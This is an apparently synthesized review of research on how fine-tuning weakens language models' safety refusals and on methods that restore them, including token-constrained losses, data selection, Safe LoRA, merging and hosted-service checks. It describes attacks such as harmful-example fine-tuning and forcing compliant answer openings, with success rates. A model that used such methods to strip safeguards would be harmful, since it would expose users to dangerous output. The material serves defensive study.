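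Some behavior may return even without matching prompts. Thinking Machines trained a model on 5,120 scored attempts at a single mathematics problem, and the model roughly matched its teacher on a whole mathematics competition. In Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues' science run, general-purpose prompts raised the score on a programming test from 54.8% to 63.4%, close to the original 65.8%. Refusals might recover in the same way, but neither group tested them.

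Prompts that overlap with the new task cause the opposite problem, erasing what the model has just learned. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a model that had improved at mathematics through reinforcement learning and distilled it from its earlier checkpoint, using mathematics prompts. The model lost all of its gains. Thinking Machines avoided this by using prompts unrelated to its documents, and Guo and colleagues avoided it by adding a second teacher. Neither solution is easy for a security company that trains a model to analyze malware, for example, because the released model may refuse some of the requests the company wants its model to answer.

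The teacher also becomes less useful as an answer gets longer. When Li, Zuo and colleagues had a teacher take over a student's partial solutions, its accuracy advantage fell from 37 percentage points after 1,000 tokens to 2 points after 16,000. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also lists unreliable guidance on student-written text among the method's failures, along with mismatched tokenizers. Using an earlier version of the same model as the teacher avoids the tokenizer problem.

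*EOPSA* (2026) reports that once an answer to a harmful request has begun unsafely, the teacher's later scores become unreliable. An example from Thinking Machines shows why. A student treated a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, and the teacher penalized the tokens that began the mistaken reasoning but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable by then. The later steps of a harmful answer could likewise score well after an opening such as "Sure, here is how". Erichson and Dong found that their training changed the model mostly near the early tokens that determine whether it complies. Short samples should therefore capture most of what the teacher can teach about refusals, though they would miss a model that begins with a refusal and complies later.

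## Limiting what the training run can change: protected opening words and filtered examples

Using the released model to restore refusals requires harmful prompts, which the updating party has to find or generate. Some methods need only the released model, the customer's own file and control of the training loop. Learning without Forgetting is one of these, but it constrains the model on every token it is being trained to produce. Newer methods protect only the opening words of a refusal, or skip the examples that would change the model most.

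### Why refusals depend on the first few words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for protecting opening words. The researchers gave Llama-2-7B-Chat the 330 harmful instructions from the earlier study by Qi, Zeng and colleagues, and 96.1% of its answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Such openings reduce harmful answers even in a model without safety training. The pretrained Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, but to only 2.1% when the researchers began each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". Text that begins this way seldom goes on to help, so the model had already learned the pattern in pretraining.

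Safety training seems to rely on this shortcut. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the released and pretrained models was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so the released model behaves much like the pretrained one after the opening. When given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases.

Even on harmless data, fine-tuning changes the model's predictions most at these same opening tokens. A chat model is very likely to open with a phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", but answers in a customer's training file may start directly with a summary or a database query. This mismatch produces large gradients on the first tokens, and Qi, Panda and colleagues suggest that the resulting updates also disturb the openings of refusals. Consistent with this, training on chat summaries raised the attack success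 rate (ASR) from 1.5% to 22.1% in the first 10 steps, and only to 25.5% after more than 600.

### A loss that holds the first five tokens

Their remedy for the fine-tuner is a loss that limits how far each token's probability can move:

L = −Σₜ (2/βₜ) · log σ(βₜ · log Rₜ), with Rₜ = p_θ(yₜ) / p_released(yₜ).

Here yₜ is token t of the customer's answer, σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and βₜ sets the strength of the limit at that position. Both probabilities depend on the prompt and the tokens before yₜ. The gradient is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, multiplied by

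wₜ = 2 / (1 + Rₜ^βₜ).

At the start of training, Rₜ and wₜ are both 1 for every token, so the first step is an ordinary training step. As the model learns a token, Rₜ grows and wₜ shrinks. Qi, Panda and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token's probability has risen tenfold, its weight is 2/(1 + 10²) ≈ 0.02 when β is 2, so training on that token has nearly stopped. When β is 0.1, the weight is still 0.89. The released model's probabilities never change, so a user can compute them once, and the loss uses only one number per token instead of a full distribution.

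The constraint starts out weak, so the researchers also used a warm-up, raising the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps. The table shows the effects of the constraint and the warm-up separately for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each cell gives the ASR, followed by the task score where there is one, both as percentages.

| Training data | Plain | Plain with warm-up | Constrained with warm-up |
|---|---|---|---|
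| 100 harmful examples | 88.9 | 89.4 | 4.6 |
| "Obedient agent" examples | 79.5 | 44.8 | 8.1 |
| Chat summaries | 23.4 / 51.7 | 3.8 / 51.9 | 3.2 / 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4 / 99.1 | 3.3 / 99.1 | 3.2 / 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3 / 41.7 | 2.9 / 41.6 | 2.0 / 37.4 |

Qi, Panda and colleagues' conclusion that most of the protection comes from the constrained loss holds only for harmful data. There, warm-up alone barely helped, and the loss without warm-up left an ASR of 29.1%. On harmless data, nearly all the protection came from warm-up, which cut the ASR for chat summaries to 3.8% without lowering the task score. The constrained loss without warm-up left it at 23.1%. A user with harmless data should therefore try ten steps of warm-up before anything more elaborate, although this evidence comes from one model released in 2023. Customers of OpenAI's service can't set a warm-up, because they can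 only scale the learning rate as a whole.

Where the constraint applies also matters. With β set to 2 for every token, the model remained safe after training on harmful data, but its GSM8K score fell to 2.1%. With β set to 0.1 for every token, training on harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 86.2%.

### Deeper refusals and hardening before release

The same paper also describes how the developer can make refusals depend less on their opening words. Each training example pairs a harmful request with the beginning of a harmful answer, up to 100 tokens long, and then switches abruptly to a refusal. The model learns to stop partway through a harmful answer.

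Qi, Panda and colleagues lacked Meta's training data, so they applied this to the released Llama-2-7B-Chat, using 256 such examples mixed with the model's own answers to ordinary instructions. After a five-token harmful opening, the retrained model continued harmfully in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. It also kept more of its safety training after harmless fine-tuning, with an attack success rate (ASR) of 2.1% after training on chat summaries. But fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples still raised the ASR to 55.2%. Someone with an open-weight model could run this training too, but would need harmful answers as well as refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged form of preference training suppresses unsafe text 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO between tokens 20 and 100 of an answer.

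More ambitious work tries to harden a model before release so that later fine-tuning, careless or malicious, cannot easily remove its safeguards. So far, these defenses have not proved durable. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, note that papers on such defenses often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, but the best result in other researchers' tests is several hundred. Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested a range of hardened models and found none that withstood the full set of attacks while keeping its abilities. One defense lowered harmfulness after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, but made almost no difference against deliberate attacks. Another did somewhat better against attacks but cut the model's score on a broad knowledge test from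 about 45% to 18%. The protection from removing dangerous technical material from the pretraining data seems to last longer, but Casper and colleagues report that this method doesn't work for simpler tendencies such as refusing harmful requests.

### Pinning a few words: Safety Token Regularization

Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, protect particular words wherever they might occur. They looked at the stock phrases with which safe models refuse and picked three common words, "I", "cannot" and "can't". Their method, Safety Token Regularization, adds a penalty to the ordinary loss:

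L = L_task + λ · (1/T) · Σₜ Σₖ (z_released,ₜₖ − z_θ,ₜₖ)²,

where z is a logit, t runs over the T tokens of a training example and k over the protected tokens. This amounts to Learning without Forgetting cut down to a few entries of the vocabulary. It should interfere less with the task, because the token the customer wants the model to learn is usually not one of the protected ones.

After LoRA training on Alpaca, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 23.7% or 31.7% of the time, depending on the size of the added matrices. Protecting only the opening word "I" lowered these rates to 2.9% and 0.0%. On a Llama-3.1 model, the rates fell from 13.8% and 14.5% to 3.1% and 1.5%, against 1.4% at release. After training on 100 harmful examples, a Llama-3 model gave harmful answers 47.3% of the time with plain LoRA and 4.0% with "I" and "cannot" protected. Its rate before training was 12.7%, so the protected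 model became more cautious than the original. Bach and Tran did not test whether it also refused more harmless requests.

The method's drawbacks are modest. Each training step took 1.34 times as long as with plain LoRA, and the model's error on held-out Alpaca examples rose from 0.79 to between 0.80 and 0.81. In that comparison, however, the researchers counted successful attacks by searching answers for refusal phrases, which is a weak check on a method that protects the words in those phrases. The main results are more convincing because they come from a safety classifier.

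It is less clear why the method works. Holding a token's logit in place doesn't fix its probability, because other logits can still rise. If "I" has a logit of 5 and "Sure" has 3, "I" is about seven times as likely. Raising "Sure" to 8 incurs no penalty but makes it about 20 times as likely as "I". Bach and Tran also found that protecting randomly chosen tokens made the model safer, and they describe the mechanism as uncertain.

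One possible explanation is that all logits come from the same internal activations, so holding any few of them in place limits how much the whole model can change. Results on commonsense questions are consistent with this. With larger added matrices, plain LoRA training became unstable and average accuracy fell to 50.8%, while the penalized model reached 67.5%. If this explanation is right, the choice of safety words may matter less than limiting how much the model changes.

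### Leaving out the examples with the largest gradients

Bach and colleagues, whose tests of EWC and a KL penalty came up earlier, developed a method that changes the data and leaves the loss alone. For every batch, it does the following:

1. It computes the loss on each example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the average, which leaves about 68%.
2. It computes the size of the gradient each remaining example would produce.
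3. It trains only on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median, which by default make up a fifth of the batch.

The examples with the largest gradients were mostly short. In Dolly, a public collection of harmless instructions, their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, compared with 54.6 in the middle group, and many of the examples were classification or factual questions. The researchers attribute the large gradients to a mismatch between the released model's wordy style and the training file's terse answers. Qi, Panda and colleagues give a similar explanation for the large gradients on opening tokens.

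The table shows the ASR averaged over four tasks learned in turn. O-LoRA is an existing method that keeps the LoRA updates for different tasks perpendicular to one another.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
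| Gradient-based selection | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Gradient-based selection had the lowest average ASR on every model and clearly beat the KL penalty. According to the paper's text, EWC worsened safety on LLaMA-3.1, but its average ASR of 40.2% is lower than the 44.2% for plain fine-tuning. EWC did worse than plain fine-tuning only on HarmBench, where the ASR was 27.8% for plain fine-tuning and 5.0% for gradient-based selection.

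Part of the benefit comes from training on less data. On LLaMA-3.1, random selection achieved almost half of the total reduction. The lead over O-LoRA is also uncertain because the ASR varied widely between stages, with standard deviations of 17 and 28 points on LLaMA-3.1. O-LoRA added only 3% to training time, compared with about 50% for gradient-based selection, but its average task score on Qwen2.5 was about five points lower.

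Despite discarding so many examples, selection kept average task scores within a point of plain fine-tuning on LLaMA-3.1 and raised them on both Qwen models. It also slowed learning, which the averages don't show. Immediately after training on GSM8K, Qwen3 solved 69.9% of the problems with selection and 76.6% without it. After two more tasks, it solved 61.8% with selection and 40.4% without, because the plainly trained model had forgotten more. A customer with only one task would therefore get the lower initial score without the later benefit. The filter could also work against customers whose files mix long answers with short labels, since it would tend to discard the labels.

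Gradient clipping, a standard technique that limits the size of each update, does not achieve the same effect. On Qwen2.5, the best setting left an attack success rate of 31.2%. Customers of most hosted services can't compute gradients, but they could rewrite terse answers in the model's usual style. That might reduce the mismatch while making the model wordier, but neither group tested it.

### What harmless fine-tuning breaks

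Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that a fine-tuned model can still internally represent a request as harmful, but this representation no longer leads to a refusal. When they trained all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on only 100 Alpaca examples, its attack success rate (ASR) rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. On Qwen2.5-7B, it rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

To see what had changed, they converted the activations at each layer into next-token scores, as if that layer were the last. After fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose through the later layers, but the scores for words that begin a compliant answer rose further. The clearest change in the weights was also near the output. Refusals became 11.2 times as sensitive to small weight changes in one part of the final layer, while answers to science questions became only 1.2 times as sensitive, as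 measured by the Fisher information that EWC also uses.

Two other experiments are weaker evidence than they seem. Copying the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one restored 96.9% of refusal's lead over compliance. But those activations almost completely determine the next token, so copying them would restore refusals wherever in the model the damage had occurred. The researchers also started answers with "I'm sorry", which cut one damaged Llama's attack success rate from 59.6% to 2.1% without any training. They take this to mean that the model had kept its safety knowledge, but in tests by Qi, Panda and colleagues, an apologetic opening had a similar effect on a pretrained Llama-2 that had no safety training.

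The small number of examples needed for repair is better evidence that most of the safety training survived. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. However, a model that had learned to refuse almost everything would also have an ASR of zero. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested general knowledge and reasoning after the repair, but those tests don't measure over-refusal.

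Their results also show that carefully choosing harmless examples doesn't guarantee that a model stays safe. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely their gradients matched those from harmful data in direction. Training on the 100 least similar examples still raised the ASR to at least 52.7%. This doesn't contradict Bach and colleagues, who ranked examples by the size of the gradient and trained with LoRA.

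LoRA itself gave strong protection at first, holding Llama-3.1's attack success rate to 2.4% after 100 examples, but the rate reached 44.8% after 5,000. A safety check after a small trial run could therefore badly mislead a user about the full run.

### Safety behavior that does not begin with a refusal

The two token-based methods assume that safety behavior has a recognizable wording. But a developer may also have trained a model to give a frightened user the number of a crisis line, to include a warning about doses when answering a question about medicines, or to help with part of a request and leave out the dangerous part, and none of these responses has to start with "I cannot". The constrained loss would protect them only if they depended on the first five tokens, and Safety Token Regularization would protect them only through whatever general restraint it puts on the model. The tests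 can also miss the loss of these behaviors, since a model can refuse every request in a set of harmful requests and still have stopped giving warnings.

Even refusals don't always fit the pattern. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that other researchers have bypassed defenses that act only on the first tokens of a response.

Recent work still focuses on refusal. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) presents a defense for models that write code and measures it partly by the probability that an answer starts with one of 22 refusal phrases. Harmful fine-tuning cut that probability to between 0.03 and 0.07 on five models, and the defense recovered 63% to 83% of the loss. *RefusalGuard* (2026) protects the model's internal representation of refusal instead of the wording of refusals. This might cover refusals with unusual phrasing, but not a warning inside a helpful answer.

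Gradient-based selection is less limited in this respect because nothing in it refers to refusals. Bach and colleagues also tested the models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Gradient-based selection scored 3.1 to 4.3 points higher than plain fine-tuning on the three models, while random selection gained less than a point. This is modest evidence that gradient-based selection preserves more than refusals, but truthfulness is only one of the things a developer might have taught.

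Bach and Tran suggest that users could preserve other behavior by finding and protecting the tokens that go with it. That could work for a fixed disclaimer, but a dosage warning can take many forms. A user would also first have to know that the developer had trained the model to give one.

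## Repairing the weights with two checkpoints: Safe LoRA and model merging

An updating party that can't list everything the developer taught can still measure how the teaching changed the weights. If the developer published both the pretrained and the released model, subtracting one from the other gives, for each layer,

V = W_released − W_pretrained.

*Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) treats V, the difference between the two checkpoints' weights, as a record of the safety training and uses it to repair a model after fine-tuning, with no safety data or further training. MagMax starts from the same difference. Many open-weight families, including Llama and Qwen, offer both checkpoints.

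However, V reflects much more than safety training. Between the two checkpoints, the developer also taught the model to hold a conversation and follow instructions, and subtraction can't separate these changes. Hsu and colleagues describe V as the product of instruction tuning and safety training together. A repair based on V could therefore work because V points toward safety, or simply because the repair undoes part of the fine-tuning. In the second case, the repair would bring back the released model's other behavior along with its refusals, and would also tend to undo the new task.

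### How Safe LoRA changes an update

LoRA training produces an update ΔW for each matrix it adapts. Safe LoRA processes each update after training has finished:

1. It multiplies ΔW by a matrix C built from V, which keeps mainly the part of the update that lies along directions the developer's training also changed.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW.
3. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, CΔW replaces ΔW. Otherwise the update stays as it is.

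A low similarity therefore triggers the projection. Users can instead project a fixed number of updates, starting with the least similar. One sentence in the paper suggests choosing the most similar, but this conflicts with its formula and figures.

The exact projection uses C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Hsu and colleagues normally use a version that takes about 1/250 of the time to compute,

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖,

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries.

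A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let V = (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, and let the update be (1, 0). The exact projection is (0.36, 0.48), the point on the line through V that is closest to the update. The approximate formula gives (0.18, 0.24), which has the same direction but half the length, because it divides by 0.5 where the exact formula divides by 0.25. Both results have a similarity of 0.6 with the original update, so the method would keep the update at a threshold of 0.35 and replace it at 0.7.

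In a real model, the approximate formula can shrink an update much more than this. Suppose the developer's training changed every weight in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix by about 0.001 in a random pattern. Then ‖V‖ is about 4.1, and V multiplies the length of any input by at most about 0.13. C would therefore shrink every update to at most 0.13²/4.1, or about 0.4%, of its size. Real training leaves a less random pattern, so some directions would shrink less, but the projection could still nearly delete an update.

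The exact formula can have the opposite problem of changing nothing. If V is square and has full rank (no two inputs give the same output), C is the identity matrix. But Hsu and colleagues found that the exact version repaired a Llama-2 model trained on harmful examples, lowering its harmfulness from 4.66 to 1.18 as rated by GPT-4 on a scale from 1 to 5. The approximate version lowered it to 1.06. The computed projection in the exact version must therefore have differed from the identity, perhaps because V lacked full rank or because of numerical error.

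### The original tests

In their most realistic test, Hsu and colleagues trained models to summarize chats, using 1,000 ordinary examples and 100 harmful ones. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) and then a score for overlap with reference summaries, both as percentages.

| Model | As released | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 3.0 / 34.0 | 45.5 / 50.7 | 8.8 / 49.8 |
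| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 6.4 / 28.7 | 20.6 / 49.4 | 10.3 / 49.0 |
| Gemma | 2.1 / 32.4 | 93.3 / 50.0 | 32.4 / 46.5 |

The Llama-2 result is the best evidence that the repair can be selective. Safe LoRA projected only 7 of the model's 64 updates, removing most of the harmful compliance while preserving nearly all of the new skill. Llama-3 needed projections on about 35% of its updates, and Gemma remained far less safe than at release. When the summaries contained no harmful examples, Safe LoRA lowered Llama-2's ASR from 9.7% to 3.9% but made almost no difference on Llama-3, where plain training had done little damage.

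These ASRs count any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack, which can exaggerate the harm. After training on Alpaca, Llama-2 had an ASR of 86.7%, but GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama-2's answers at an average of only 2.25 out of 5. Safe LoRA lowered the ASR to 6.7% and the average harmfulness to 1.09.

Two other results look more as if the projection simply undid the fine-tuning. When all the training examples were harmful, Hsu and colleagues projected every update. The repaired Llama-2 had the same ASR as the released model, 3.0%, and almost the same score for general conversation, 6.34 against 6.31. Deleting the updates would have given almost the same result. They also replaced the pretrained model in V with a copy of the released model that they had trained on harmful examples, and the repair worked about equally well. If the projection mostly removed the update,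 these two quite different versions of V would have about the same effect.

### Safe LoRA in other researchers' tests

In Alssum and colleagues' tests with 10% harmful data, Safe LoRA left ASRs of 24.4% on GSM8K, 72.4% on SST2 and 35.5% on code, compared with 76.7%, 78.3% and 86.9% for plain fine-tuning. DER, which replays safety examples, never exceeded 5.9%. Safe LoRA's task scores stayed within two points of plain fine-tuning, but many attacks still succeeded, especially on SST2.

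Ruellan and Benavides-Prado applied it to their models after each of three tasks, with a threshold of 0.5. On Llama-3, the average ASR fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, while the refusal rate on the harmless requests in OR-Bench-hard rose from 11.1% to 43.7%. The released model's rates were 5.8% and 72.4%, so both had moved slightly more than halfway back to their original values. They present this as a trade-off between safety and over-refusal, but as retention of the original behavior it is a partial success on both measures. Partly undoing the fine-tuning would produce the same pattern.

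On Mistral, the same threshold didn't help at all. The average ASR was 72.4% with Safe LoRA and 69.6% without it. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then varied the threshold for one task order:

| Threshold | ASR on Mistral |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 77.5 |
| 0.3 | 72.9 |
| 0.5 | 77.5 |
| 1.0 | 50.4 |
| Released model, for comparison | 52.1 |

At a threshold of 1.0, Safe LoRA projects essentially every update, which brought the number of harmful answers to 240 requests within four of the released model's. Task performance was not measured after the repair, so this setting may also have removed the new skills. Projecting only the ten least similar of 128 matrices achieved little on either model, with average ASRs of 74.7% on Mistral and 36.5% on Llama-3. The small, selective repair that worked on Llama-2 therefore doesn't seem to generalize, and a user can't choose the threshold without testing both safety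 and the task.

### AsFT: applying the constraint during training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, argue that Safe LoRA damages task performance because it changes some layers abruptly and leaves their neighbors alone. Their method uses V as a constraint throughout training instead, with the loss

L = L_task + λ · ‖(I − C)ΔW‖²,

where I is the identity matrix and C is the exact projection. The model can move freely along V but pays a cost for moving in any perpendicular direction.

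They support this by measuring how far a model's weights can move before the model becomes unsafe. Llama-2's weights could move about 13 times as far along V as along a direction learned from harmful data. The ratio was about 44 for Qwen-2 and 67 for Gemma-2. They call this long, thin safe region a "narrow safety basin". The comparison is somewhat one-sided, since training on harmful data is meant to find a direction that makes the model unsafe.

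The main tests used 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The table shows averages over four tasks on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The harmful score is the percentage of answers that a separate model labeled unsafe.

| Method | Harmful score | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 35.5 | 63.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 14.5 | 62.2 |
| Lisa | 10.8 | 63.0 |
| AsFT | 6.9 | 65.6 |

AsFT beat Safe LoRA on both measures, and any λ between 0.1 and 10 worked reasonably well. On news classification, it also had the lowest harmful score on all four models that Yang and colleagues tested. The evidence is weaker for users with harmless data. In the one run on harmless data, which used news articles, plain fine-tuning left a harmful score of only 2.4%, which AsFT lowered to 1.6%.

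Yang and colleagues also tried penalizing movement along V, which did not reduce harm. They take this as confirmation that V is the safe direction, but the same result would occur if very little of an ordinary update lay along V. Penalizing that small part would hardly restrain training, while penalizing everything else would restrain nearly the whole update. Their measurements suggest that harmful updates do lie mostly outside V, since their cosine similarity with V averaged only 0.0006. A penalty on the size of the whole update, without reference to V, would be a useful control, but their six comparison methods did not include one.

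For models without a public pretrained checkpoint, Yang and colleagues offer a variant that learns harmful directions from harmful examples and steers training away from them. In tests with different amounts of news data, its average harmful score was 9.0%, compared with 14.8% for plain fine-tuning and 3.2% for the standard version. The variant requires the user to find harmful training data, so it loses the method's main advantage.

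### EnchTable: a correction learned from harmful data

Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ENCHTABLE*, try to obtain a purer record of safety than V. They start from a safety-trained model with the same architecture as the model that needs repair. An updating party could use the released model for this. The method, EnchTable, has three steps:

1. It trains a copy of the safe model on harmful questions and answers from BeaverTails. The training uses a linear approximation of the model, because earlier research found that changes learned this way interfere less with other skills.
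2. It subtracts the unsafe copy from the safe model. Both had the same instruction tuning, so much of it should cancel out. The difference, Δ, is the correction.
3. It adds Δ to the fine-tuned model after scaling it to a tenth of the length of the task update. In layers where the main directions of Δ and the task update overlap, it scales Δ down further.

Measuring the task update also requires the pretrained checkpoint, so the user needs more than with Safe LoRA. However, the user can apply one correction to many fine-tuned models of the same architecture.

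Wu and colleagues tested three specialized Llama-3 models published by others, plus a code model they trained themselves with LoRA from the released Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each cell shows the percentage of unsafe answers, then the task score. The EnchTable results are for the version that changes only the attention layers.

| Model | Fine-tuned | Safe LoRA | EnchTable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published code model | 80.2 / 67.4 | 4.8 / 53.7 | 2.9 / 63.2 |
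| Published math model | 47.1 / 59.7 | 57.6 / 3.0 | 0.9 / 57.8 |
| Published medical model | 8.3 / 73.7 | 4.8 / 56.9 | 0.3 / 70.1 |
| Code model trained with LoRA | 27.3 / 60.1 | 2.7 / 58.6 | 5.1 / 59.5 |

Safe LoRA destroyed the math model's ability and also made it less safe. This makes sense if the projection mostly shrinks the update and the model's creators started from pretrained Llama-3, because shrinking the update would move the model back toward weights with neither math training nor safety training. Two general merging methods in the same comparison gave this model almost the same ability and safety scores, which suggests that all three methods produced similar models.

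The last row is the most relevant to an updating party, because its model started from the released one. In that row, Safe LoRA was safer than EnchTable and nearly as good at code. Its 2.7% unsafe rate was close to the released model's 3.0%. But if the released model was already good at code, Safe LoRA would have scored well even if it had deleted most of the update, so the row doesn't show how much new skill survived.

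EnchTable did well on the published models, and a version that changes the feed-forward layers instead barely changed the math and medical scores. But the method is sensitive to its settings. In tests on the code model, the unsafe rate was below the released Llama-3's only when the scaling factor was between about 0.10 and 0.14. Without the scaling step, the correction had no effect on safety.

The repaired math and medical models also gave fewer unsafe answers than the released Llama-3, so they may have become too cautious. Wu and colleagues, like Yang and colleagues, used measures that would not detect excessive caution.

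### Averaging the released and fine-tuned weights

The simplest repair doesn't use V at all. Farn, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, fine-tune a model as usual and then average it with the released model:

θ_merged = (1 − λ) · θ_released + λ · θ_fine-tuned.

Every updating party with access to the weights has both models, so this needs no pretrained checkpoint and no safety data. Rearranging the formula gives

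θ_merged = θ_released + λ · (θ_fine-tuned − θ_released),

which shows that the method keeps a fraction λ of the update in every layer. In the two-dimensional example, a λ of 0.5 turns (1, 0) into (0.5, 0). Someone who trained with LoRA can get the same result by multiplying the added matrices' combined update by λ.

Farn and colleagues tested this on Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B, using harmless data for reasoning, medical advice, code and tool use. They trained each combination three times. Plain fine-tuning raised the ASR in every case. Averaging often brought it close to the released model's level while matching or improving on the fine-tuned model's task performance. Dropout and weight decay, two standard ways to limit overfitting, helped only slightly.

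A partial update can give a model a new skill without removing its refusals, because the two need not change at the same rate. If 60% of an update is enough to learn a task but not enough to suppress refusals, averaging the weights preserves both. Farn and colleagues found that behavior changes smoothly between the released and fine-tuned models, so a user can try several values of λ and choose a compromise without training again.

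They chose λ by task performance on held-out data, so an ordinary user could do the same, but this doesn't guarantee an acceptable attack success rate.

Merging also restored Llama-3's ability to follow instructions. Fine-tuning had lowered its accuracy on IFEval, especially when it was trained on reasoning or medical advice, and merging brought that accuracy close to the original level. This is an advantage over methods that protect only refusals, because the user doesn't need to know what else the developer trained the model to do. However, the merged model can also inherit the released model's faults, as Farn and colleagues acknowledge.

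They did not test files with harmful examples. Averaging seems less promising there because those examples directly train the model to comply, so task learning and safety damage may increase together. They also didn't compare averaging with Safe LoRA, which would help show whether V adds anything, particularly if both methods shrank the update by the same total amount.

### Whether safety has its own place in the weights

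Ponkshe and others argued in 2025 that safety has no distinct subspace, meaning that no set of directions in the weights carries safety and little else. If they are right, a projection can't cleanly separate the safe part of an update from the useful part. Safe LoRA's uneven results fit this view, since in several tests it either left much of the harm or removed much of the skill. The main result here that counts against this view is Safe LoRA's success with 7 of 64 updates on Llama-2.

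Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, argue that safety behavior occupies a distinct region that ordinary fine-tuning hardly disturbs. They measured each model's loss on a set of texts before and after fine-tuning, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of losses. For harmful content, the correlation was between 0.85 and 0.99 on three models, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. For code, medical questions and reading comprehension, it ranged from −0.47 to 0.86.

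The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With LoRA, they were above 0.99 on all three models, yet those models answered between 21% and 26% of harmful requests, up from less than 2% at release. A model can evidently keep the same pattern of losses on harmful content and stop refusing some harmful requests. Harmful texts were also much harder for the models to predict than ordinary ones, with an average loss above 8 on Llama-3.1, compared with less than 2 for two sets of harmless instructions. Testing harmless texts that are equally hard to predict would show whether the stability is related to harm.

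Their repair method provides better evidence that safety is recoverable. It needs harmful examples and harmless ones from the task, and changes the fine-tuned weights by

Δθ = H⁻¹ · ∇L_harmful.

The gradient ∇L_harmful points in the direction that makes the harmful examples less probable. H is the curvature of the loss on the harmless examples, which measures how quickly that loss rises as the weights move. As in Refresh Learning, multiplying by an inverse favors directions in which the loss rises slowly, which here are those that harm the task least. Computing H in full is impractical for a language model, so the method approximates it and works only on the LoRA matrices.

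The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models answered after training on the harmless Dolly instructions.

| Model | As released | Plain LoRA | Safe LoRA | Curvature-aware repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 25.5 | 11.0 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0 | 24.7 | n/a | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The repair raised the loss on Dolly by 0.1 to 0.2, which undid part of what the models had learned, but all three models scored higher on school mathematics.

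This success doesn't refute Ponkshe and others, because a small change can restore refusals if the fine-tuned model is still close to a safe one, even when the same weights also serve other purposes. Averaging also requires the models to be close, but it doesn't try to find a safety direction.

The repair was also incomplete. When Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues started Llama-3.1's answers with four words or word fragments that did not belong to a refusal, the repaired model complied with 63.0% of harmful requests, compared with 47.4% for the released model, 73.4% with Safe LoRA and 78.4% after plain LoRA training. Testing only direct requests would not have revealed this weakness, because on those the repaired model was almost as safe as the original.

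## Fine-tuning on the developer's servers: OpenAI and Microsoft

Customers of a hosted fine-tuning service can't merge or project weights, because they never receive them. An OpenAI customer supplies a training file and settings, and can then send requests to the new model and to checkpoints from the last three passes through the data. The customer also writes the prompts the model receives in use. The provider keeps the weights, the loss function, the safety data and the tests that determine whether the customer may use the result.

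Reinforcement fine-tuning came closest to letting customers set an objective. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* reference lists several kinds of grader, including Python code, that a customer can use to score the model's answers. A grader could in principle have rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests. But customers in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* reported that only o4-mini supported this method, and OpenAI retired fine-tuned versions of o4-mini in October 2026.

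### Checks before and after training

Microsoft, which sells fine-tuning of OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, runs two automatic checks. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes them:

1. Before training, the service screens the customer's file for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds such content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer gets a message naming the categories.
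2. After training, the service simulates conversations with the new model and looks for the same kinds of harm in its answers. If the rate is too high, the customer can't deploy the model. The message names the categories and advises the customer to review its training data.

Microsoft doesn't charge for a job that fails either check. It stores only the verdict, and customers can't change the thresholds.

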